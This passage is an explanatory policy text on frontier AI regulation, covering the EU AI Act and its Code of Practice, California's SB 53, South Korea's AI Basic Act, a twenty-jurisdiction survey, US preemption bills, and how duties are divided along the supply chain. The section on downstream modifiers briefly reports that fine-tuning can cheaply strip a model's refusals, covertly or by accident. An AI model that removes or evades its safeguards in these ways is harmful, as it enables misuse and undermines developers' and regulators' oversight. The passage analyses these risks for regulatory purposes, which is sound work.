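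The order reflects what the law compels, but a company may follow a ministry's advice more carefully than a statute that nobody enforces. Many laws also combine several forms. The EU, for example, imposes a direct duty and offers a code as one way to meet it.

### Advice and promises

Advice is most useful to a developer that already wants to reduce a risk but lacks a method. It can gain some legal effect later, because a court deciding whether a company was careless may consider what official guidance recommended. Until then, nobody can order the developer to follow it.

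The White House accord of 29 September 2026 belongs at this end of the scale. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It is slightly stronger than plain advice because six named companies made a public promise, and a company that misleads customers about its practices may break consumer protection law. Its terms go further than some binding laws, since SB 53 does not require an external audit.

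The force of a voluntary text also depends on who accepts it. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed about Canada said the country's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it. But a government may have good reasons to avoid compulsion. India's 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents with no threat of penalties for reporting, so that companies have less reason to hide their failures.

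### Guidance that firms obey without a penalty

Japan relies on guidance much more than on penalties. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule aimed at general-purpose AI, but they found 25 relevant provisions in four guidance documents and a strategy. One of these documents, from 2026, covers how government bodies buy and use generative AI. Its check sheets impose testing and conformity requirements on suppliers, with one check before release and another after any major update of the model. Suppliers must meet these requirements to sell to the government, but other companies can ignore them.

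Japanese guidance may have influence beyond procurement. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's main example was guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name its target, though companies understood who it was. This is thin evidence about AI developers, because it comes from an anonymous interview and the example concerns another industry. The claim is plausible for a firm that depends on Japanese ministries for contracts and approvals, but less so for a foreign developer that sells subscriptions to Japanese consumers online.

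A licence can have a similar effect. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) issued a guidance note in 2026 that is legally only advice, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Financial supervisors can exert this pressure because they already oversee the firms and speak to them regularly. Schwab and colleagues classed 55 recommendations in their survey as enforceable, and 15 of these come from five documents on AI in finance, none of which is a statute.

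This method has limited reach. A financial supervisor can tell a bank to test a chatbot before customers use it, but it has no power over the developer that trained the model. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in rules for particular sectors, only four concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of them is enforceable. Procurement and licensing therefore suit the use layer better than the model layer, unless the government buys directly from the developer.

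### What a signatory of the EU Code can rely on

Article 55 of the EU AI Act briefly states binding duties for developers of models with systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how many tests are enough. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that supply the detail. Under Article 55(2), a developer may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that does not follow a code must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

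A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one has a stronger effect because it gives a company a presumption of conformity. The authorities must then treat the company as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers the duty, unless they can show otherwise. As Schwab and colleagues explain, the Act grants this presumption only for harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Code is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give a company this presumption.

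Suppose the AI Office doubts that the developer of Heron, the model in the earlier example, tested it properly. If a harmonised standard existed, the developer could show that it had run the prescribed tests, and the AI Office would have to rebut the presumption that it had complied. Without a standard, the developer can offer good evidence by showing that it followed every step of the Code, but the AI Office may still decide that the tests were too weak for Article 55. If the developer had departed from the Code, it would have lost its simplest argument but would not automatically have broken the Act.

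In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate. Their assessment covers the Code's text and does not establish that any signatory complies with the law.

Article 56 originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Omnibus, the EU's July 2026 package of amendments, deleted this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". Signatories can still rely on the Code, but the Commission can no longer use approval to give it formal status beyond the companies that signed. A harmonised standard is now the most obvious way to give developers more certainty. Under the Omnibus, a defined class of providers also now reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through the member states.

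The Code might still influence companies outside the EU, but researchers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a developer can, at little cost, sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Another argument is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Each argument can be correct for some duties. A developer can easily limit a report to one authority, but if it removes dangerous material from the training data, every customer gets the safer model.

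### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

The American state laws on frontier models leave most of the detail to the developer and then hold it to what it wrote. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer:

- sets and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
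- reduces these risks, and reviews whether it has done enough before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased model parameters from theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law sets the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to commit to. Suppose a company's framework promises to delay the release of any model that breaks into a test network in at least 20 per cent of attempts. If the company releases a model that succeeds in 30 per cent, it violates its framework and therefore the law. If it had set the limit at 60 per cent, the same release would have been lawful. A company that sets a strict limit thus takes on more legal risk than one that promises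 little, which gives both a reason to write vaguely.

SB 53 limits this problem in two ways. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so journalists and customers can see when it lowers a standard. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it implements the framework. Publication works only if somebody reads the documents and can judge them, and the developer may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

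The law also imposes direct duties. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days.

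New York's RAISE Act follows much of this approach but allows only 72 hours for an incident report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also relies on published frameworks. The public can read more under SB 53 than under the EU Code, which reserves the full framework for the AI Office, but the regulator has less to check.

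### South Korea's direct duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act puts duties on AI companies without requiring them to write their own rules first. An operator whose system meets the Act's conditions for advanced AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has carried out these duties. Among the jurisdictions they surveyed, Schwab and colleagues found binding risk-assessment duties on AI providers across the whole economy only in South Korea and the EU.

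A company cannot weaken a direct duty by promising less, but the duty can still leave much unspecified. The EU Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, whereas Schwab and colleagues found no catastrophic risk named in the Korean Act. An operator in Korea could thoroughly assess errors in public services and give much less attention to whether its model helps people make weapons.

An implementing decree sets the compute threshold and determines which national defence and security systems fall outside the Act. The government can change a decree more easily than parliament can amend a statute, which makes the law easier to keep up to date but also gives the government considerable control over what the law covers.

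When the survey closed in July 2026, Korea's general law imposed no duty to report serious incidents to an authority, although a draft notice under the Act was out for consultation and might partly fill the gap. Voluntary guidelines for the financial sector ask companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident might threaten the wider system, but set no consequence for failing to do so. Korea, which has some of the strongest duties on the scale, therefore relied on one of the weaker forms for incident reporting, and only in finance.

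### Principles or detailed rules

Besides choosing a requirement's legal force, a government has to decide how detailed to make it. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain this choice with driving laws. A rule sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, while a principle requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed. For AI, a principle might require developers to keep risks acceptable, and a rule might prescribe a particular test before release.

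A rule gives companies certainty and is cheaper to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether the company followed it. But whoever writes the rule must know which behaviour reduces the risk, and companies may follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which built diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. A principle needs fewer updates than a rule and lets companies find better methods, but companies are less sure what the law requires, and the regulator needs enough expertise to judge each case.

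Few laws are purely one or the other, so Schuett and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each requirement. A government should first ask how specific the requirement can sensibly be. A detailed rule makes more sense if experts understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it, and if companies need a high degree of certainty. The government should then decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether anyone can supervise the body that writes the detail.

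They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a UK government paper. They concluded that a law could already specify what information developers should report about their models, but should not yet define which dangerous abilities require extra safeguards. They recommend starting with binding principles, supervising companies closely and urgently building up regulators' expertise, then making the rules more detailed as good practices emerge.

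This advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. They assume, for example, that developers have the most expertise but that their interests differ from the public's. That difference could support either approach, since a company may abuse the freedom a principle gives it or follow a detailed rule only on paper. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they could design them. That is reasonable, but a regulator still needs access to the tests and staff who understand them, and without these a principle comes close to self-regulation.

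SB 53 adopts the flexibility in this advice but not all of the supervision, because no state office has to approve a framework before a release. The EU arrangement is closer to the proposal, since the AI Office receives the full reasoning and can question it. Both could use a few more detailed rules without fixing every threshold. For instance, a rule could require developers to compare their safety limit with the highest success rate consistent with the test results. This requirement would have settled the hardest choice in the Heron example while still letting the company set the limit.

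Regulation can become less detailed with time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and proved burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did. AI regulators, by contrast, start with less expertise than the companies, so they have more reason to begin with principles but less ability to enforce them.

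### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues' survey, a working paper from August 2026, measures how often governments choose binding law. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, and leaves out the United States and China because the authors wanted to study places that host no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for rules in four areas:

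- assessment of systemic risks;
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them;
- prohibitions, and ways to detect violations;
- reports of serious incidents.

The researchers included laws, guidance documents and other instruments that defined general-purpose AI or a similar category, or addressed risks specific to such AI. They left out defence, court judgments and most voluntary industry commitments. They worked from the original texts, used AI to help with much of the extraction, and recorded each relevant section as a provision. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing in an area. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the rest.

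The 101 instruments identified contained 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 and Brazil 18, together more than half of the binding provisions. The UK had 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Half of the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

Of the 382 provisions, 181 were worded as recommendations, and only 32 of those came from a body that could make a company comply or explain itself. Another 94 used mandatory language, but most of these were outside binding law. Japan's procurement guideline is one reason the language and legal form of a document can differ so much.

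Governments broadly agree on what to cover, since sixteen jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas, but they agree much less on whom to bind. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned uses of AI and only 24 concerned its abilities. Ten jurisdictions had no duty of their own to report serious incidents, and outside the EU no AI provider had a binding duty to report them.

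Schwab and colleagues identify six legal architectures, by which they mean ways of combining laws, guidance and strategies.

| Architecture | How it works | Clearest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored | One general AI law, with more detailed rules beneath it | South Korea |
| Inherited | Binding rules come from the EU, and the country adds guidance | France, Germany |
| Distributed | Many guidance documents and sectoral rules, without a general AI law | UK, Australia |
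| Announced | A national strategy leads while a general law is pending | Kenya |
| Sectoral-binding | Binding rules for some sectors, with general guidance alongside | Taiwan, the UAE |
| Proposal-only | A bill, with nothing in force | Chile, Nigeria |

Several jurisdictions do not fit these categories neatly. Brazil has a general bill pending and three binding instruments in force. Japan has no binding AI instrument in the survey and no pending bill, but its guidance may influence companies more than some statutes do elsewhere.

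The 22 per cent figure is based on a count of sections, so a long guidance document adds many non-binding provisions, while a single article that binds every major developer counts once. The survey does not record whether companies comply or authorities act. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentage does not represent all jurisdictions. They also built some of their categories from EU law, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete, and relied on AI-assisted translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

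The working paper contradicts itself on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU binds model developers to carry out evaluations. Its abstract states that none does, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding evaluation duty that reaches developers. The general result changes little, since either count leaves very few such duties. The discrepancy matters more for judging the strength of the Korean law, for which the text of the Act is a better guide than the survey's total.

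### From a federal ceiling to a floor

The binding duties on frontier developers in the United States come mainly from state law, which Congress can override, or "preempt". A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets them demand more. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling. It could under a floor, but the federal limit would override any state deadline of 30 days.

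Earlier attempts to restrict state AI laws had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and tried to deny some broadband funds to states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so he had to rely on lawsuits and the threat of withheld funds.

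In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft that would have divided AI regulation between the federal government and the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), states could have continued to regulate how people use AI but not how developers build it. The restriction would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits.

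Supporters wanted one standard for the whole country. Critics replied that Congress had repeatedly failed to act on technology while states had protected people, as the head of the advocacy group ARI argued in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The disagreement is partly about timing, because if Congress blocks state rules and its own law becomes outdated, nobody else can fill the gap until the restriction expires.

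The draft was then split into several bills. The rules for the most capable models went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that companies training frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would make the bill stronger than SB 53, which gives no state office the power to stop a release in this way.

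Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar would have applied to laws already in force, but Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

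Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that changes the federal bill from a ceiling on state protections to a floor. State laws that protect people more than the bill does would survive. States could then respond to new risks before Congress does, but developers would still have to follow several sets of rules. The trade group CCIA estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. This is weak evidence about what a floor for a few frontier developers would cost, because CCIA assumed the faster adoption instead of measuring it and the estimate covers state AI laws generally.

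A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. This is easy when two laws differ only in a deadline, but harder when a state requires faster reports for fewer kinds of incident, or a published framework where federal law requires a confidential audit. The final text could reduce disputes by requiring a comparison of individual duties instead of whole laws, but Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

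It is still unclear whether the bill will pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 of the 100 senators they will normally need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto the bill.

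## How duties are divided along the supply chain

Contracts and documents passed between companies connect the rules on models with the rules on uses. A hospital that uses an AI assistant has rarely built the underlying model, and the model's developer may not know that the hospital uses it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. One company can have several of these roles at once, and its duties depend on what it does.

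EU law complicates the division of duties by using "provider" for two roles. A model's provider is normally its developer, while a system's provider is normally the company that sells the finished product under its own name, even if another company made the model.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a developer offers a language model with 405 billion parameters through a cloud service. A software vendor fine-tunes it on medical text and sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patient records and suggests changes to medication. When a record is very long, the assistant sometimes lists a drug as current although the patient has stopped taking it.

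We assume that the assistant counts as a high-risk medical device because it suggests treatment. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), medical devices stay under the AI Act's full high-risk rules, but those rules apply to them only from 2 August 2028. The table shows what each party will know and what duties it will have from that date.

| Party | What it knows | What it owes | What it must pass on |
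|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | The model's abilities and limits, to the vendor |
| Vendor | Its fine-tuning data, filters and product tests | Risk management, data governance, accuracy, monitoring after sale | Instructions to the hospital, serious incidents to the authorities |
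| Hospital | Its patients, its staff and the errors they notice | Use according to the instructions, with human oversight | Serious incidents, to the vendor and the authorities |
| Health regulator | Incidents with this product and similar ones | Supervision of the device | Safety warnings, to hospitals and vendors |

When an AI assistant built on another company's model summarises a patient's records wrongly, no single party can easily explain the fault. A doctor can see that the summary is wrong but cannot tell whether the base model, the fine-tuning or the software that retrieves the records caused it. The vendor can compare its version with the original model, but perhaps only the developer knows how the original performed on long documents. The regulator can order the vendor to correct or withdraw the assistant but cannot order the developer to change the model, because the EU's AI Office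 supervises the developer.

The fault may also affect other vendors' products. The AI Act's cooperation rules mostly concern information that suppliers give to the maker of a high-risk system. They do not require the vendor to tell the developer what went wrong, so a sensible contract would require this.

### What the developer hands over

Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them for downstream companies since August 2025, although those with models already on the market then have until August 2027. Article 53, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the documents to give companies that build on a model "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and to enable them to meet their own legal duties. Developers may protect their trade secrets.

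The minimum contents are on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- its acceptable use policy, licence and release date;
- its architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

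The information listed in Annex XII tells the vendor the longest record the model can accept, but not necessarily how accurately the model reads a record of that length, because the annex does not list test results or error rates. The developer must put its test results in the separate file that the AI Office can request. The vendor could argue that it needs these results to have a good understanding of the model's limitations, though it would have to know enough to ask for them. It would probably be right in the case of a known weakness that affects patients.

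The Code of Practice's transparency chapter notes that signatories may need to consider changes in technology and the market so that the information continues to serve its purpose (European Commission, 2025). This matters for the hospital because a new version of the model may read long records better but drug names worse.

### Suppliers without a contract

For high-risk systems, the AI Act adds a second channel, a written agreement between the vendor and its suppliers. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires them to specify in it the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The July 2026 Omnibus added AI models to the supplies covered. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and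 to make breaches punishable.

The hospital's vendor may have no contract with the model's developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes vendors that fine-tune a model through a cloud service and have a contract with the cloud company, but perhaps none with the developer or whoever supplied the data. In other cases, a company builds a general assistant on another developer's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot, and a third company adapts the assistant for a high-risk use. The company that built the assistant may also lack full information about the model.

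AI agents make it harder to divide duties. If the hospital assistant looks up drug interactions on the web, the website becomes one of its inputs, although the website's owner may not know that a medical product depends on it. Schnurr leaves open whether the owner would need a written agreement. The vendor can document its fine-tuning once, but a web source or a database of patient records may change every day, so the agreement would also have to cover updates.

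Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duties unclear or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk sectors, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. He prefers principles-based guidance with worked cases to a fixed list of documents. The think tank that published his paper received support or input from members including Microsoft, which sells access to models and has an interest in light duties. His concern is still reasonable for a website with no connection to medicine, but it is less convincing for a developer that advertises its model to hospitals.

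The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. These could help a small vendor that lacks the bargaining power to demand test results from one of the largest companies in the world.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy a general office chatbot and tell nurses to use it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Because emergency triage is a high-risk use, the hospital would become responsible for the risk management and technical documentation of a product it did not design.

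How the staff use the chatbot also matters. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exempt preparatory tasks, such as referring a person to relevant data, but not specific recommendations. A chatbot that shows the nurse a patient's earlier heart problems might qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the patients would not.

The company that first supplied the chatbot must then help the hospital. Since the Omnibus, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Kutterer criticised a similar exemption in the Council's 2022 text. The current exemption is fair to a supplier that never wanted medical customers, but it leaves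 a hospital that ignores the warning with all the duties and very little information.

Under the same draft guidelines, if a supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

The vendor is the provider of the assistant. The AI Act does not specify whether it also becomes the provider of a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change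 is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose the hospital's vendor fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10, or about 2.4 × 10^22 operations. Training the original model on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, would take about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The table compares the vendor's fine-tuning with a much smaller and a much larger modification of the same model.

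| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of original compute | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stop refusing, with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.000003% | No |
| The vendor's medical fine-tuning | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.06% | No |
| Extensive further training | 6 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes |

The vendor would have to use more than 5.2 trillion tokens, 520 times as many as it did, to exceed the threshold. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently do so and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

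A vendor that did exceed the threshold would normally have to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law would presume that the new one did too, and the vendor would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the European Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

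The vendor may not know how much compute the developer used, and Annex XII does not require the developer to disclose this. If the vendor cannot estimate the figure either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

Under the second fallback, a vendor's limit can depend heavily on whether it knows how much compute the developer used. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A vendor that knew this figure could use up to 2.1 × 10^24 operations without becoming a provider. A vendor that could not find it out would have a limit of 3.3 × 10^22, about 63 times lower, and would cross it by training the model on 80 billion tokens. The rule gives vendors a good reason to ask for the compute figure, but it penalises them if the developer refuses to answer.

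A vendor can also become the provider of a model without modifying it. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and the vendor sells a product containing the model there, the vendor is responsible for the model's documentation, even though it may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

### Small modifications that remove safeguards

The first row of the table is the most worrying. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that a model's safety training can be cheaply undone while largely preserving its abilities. In another study, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface so that it acted on harmful instructions. Removing a model's refusals takes little computation because the model already has the dangerous knowledge.

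Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Williams and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data. The hospital's vendor might therefore make the model better at reading patient records and, without noticing, more likely to explain how to poison somebody.

Compute is also a poor guide to gains in ability. Most of the techniques in a study by Davidson and colleagues, which Williams and colleagues discuss, improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The European Commission reasonably expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change a model significantly, but a modification below it may do so too.

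The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because they treat compute only as an indication that a change is significant. The AI Office could argue that somebody who stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk had changed its systemic risk and so become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that argument harder, because it states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as using more than a third of the original compute. Developers need to know which document the AI Office will follow.

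Other rules cover some of these cases. The AI Act's new ban on AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who have not consented also applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company that removed an image model's safeguards and sold the result would violate the ban, however little compute it had used. The Act has no comparable ban on models adapted to help with cyberattacks.

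### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to the problem. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by fine-tuning it or connecting it to new tools.

Governments could impose duties directly on downstream developers, so that a regulator could stop a dangerous modification itself instead of relying on the original developer to act. The main difficulty is the number of downstream developers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper appeared, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Most of these developers do not intend harm, and many could not afford a compliance department. Some could not find the risk because they reach the model only through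 an interface that somebody else controls.

Alternatively, governments could require the original developer to limit risky modifications. The developer could check who its customers are, restrict what they may fine-tune, watch for misuse, and leave a margin in its own safety assessment for later improvements. Many developers already claim to do some of this. However, a developer that is liable for everything its customers do may forbid useful modifications or store their conversations for long periods. If the rule applied only to the original developer, it could also set up a subsidiary to do the prohibited training.

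The third approach adds no new regulation. Governments would publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, the law on compensation for harm, applies to people who modify models. A court can deal with a risk that no legislator foresaw, and liability costs nothing to a company that harms nobody. But a patient who received the wrong drug would have to prove that somebody's carelessness caused the injury, with little access to the developer's or the vendor's records. Compensation is also of limited use if the disaster would bankrupt whoever caused it.

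Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everybody and duties on the original developers. They would add duties on downstream developers only if modified models continue to cause harm, and they admit that verified examples of such harm are surprisingly scarce. Combining guidance with duties is sensible, partly because Laufer and colleagues' theoretical result suggests that a weak rule for the downstream firm alone can lower safety.

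If direct duties become necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. The duties would cover those who significantly altered the model's safeguards on purpose or knowingly, or who had another reason to believe that the modification might create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. They would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

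This is a much better test than compute when someone deliberately trains a model to stop refusing, but it works less well when someone weakens the safeguards by accident. The hospital's vendor did not know it had weakened them, and a vendor that doesn't test the safeguards won't find out. The test would be stronger if anyone who fine-tuned a model with systemic risk had to run a short, standard check of its refusals before release. The developer could supply the check, so the vendor would not need to understand how the original safeguards worked.

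### Open-weight models

Dividing duties is hardest for open-weight models, because the developer loses control of a model once it publishes the parameters. For this reason, Williams and colleagues find many possible duties on original developers impractical for open models. But a vendor that has the parameters can examine and repair its version more thoroughly than one that fine-tunes through an interface. More responsibility should therefore pass to those who modify open models, even though regulators will find them hardest to identify.

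Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes how the organisation came to a similar view. After public comments on its 2023 guidance for developers, it added recommendations for those who adapt open models, the services that host them and application developers. The advice is voluntary, but it covers the hosting services, which are few enough to reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a developer that uploads its model to a site remains the provider, and the site does not take over the developer's duties.

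Under the AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical file for the AI Office or the documentation for downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the developer's paid website. A developer can still verify users' identities and include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. The developer must publish basic information about the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, which gives vendors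 some information to work from.

The open-source exemption from documentation duties does not cover the written agreement that Article 25 requires for high-risk systems. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not if the component is a general-purpose model. A small developer that publishes an open model therefore does not generally have to give documentation to the companies that use it, but it may need a written agreement with every company that puts the model into a medical device, even though it may not know these companies exist. The most practical solution would be a standard agreement that the developer publishes with the model, if the AI Office accepts it.

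### How financial supervisors reach the model

A sector regulator can influence a model's developer indirectly, through the firms it supervises. If a regulator expects a bank to test its chatbot and explain the chatbot's failures, the bank will demand test results from its vendor, and the vendor will have to ask the developer for them. Schwab and colleagues found the clearest examples in finance, though each country used a different part of financial regulation.

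In the United Kingdom, a 2026 joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience builds on the rules that require financial firms to keep important services running. South Korea's 2026 guidelines rely on ordinary supervision of financial firms, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates used consumer protection. India's document is weaker than the others because it is an advisory committee's report, not an instruction from the supervisor. It recommends a tolerant approach that encourages firms to disclose problems early.

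Schwab and colleagues think the supervisor's existing relationship with its firms matters more than the legal basis. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the documents.

The pressure weakens with each contract. A large bank can refuse to buy a model without adequate test results, while a small insurer may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Even the large bank cannot make the developer retrain the model, and it may learn nothing about dangerous abilities that do not affect banking. Health regulators have a similar problem. Singapore's health authorities have published three provisions on evaluating general-purpose models themselves, but none is enforceable.

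### Failures that trigger no duty

When regulators apply existing rules to AI, the events that trigger those rules stay the same. Suppose a bank's AI assistant wrongly tells 5,000 customers in financial difficulty that they cannot pause their loan payments. No personal data leaks, the service stays online and no transaction looks suspicious. Schwab and colleagues explain that such an incident may not trigger any reporting duty, however serious its consequences. A British bank might still have to report it under its general duty to be open with regulators, but a company outside a supervised sector has no such duty.

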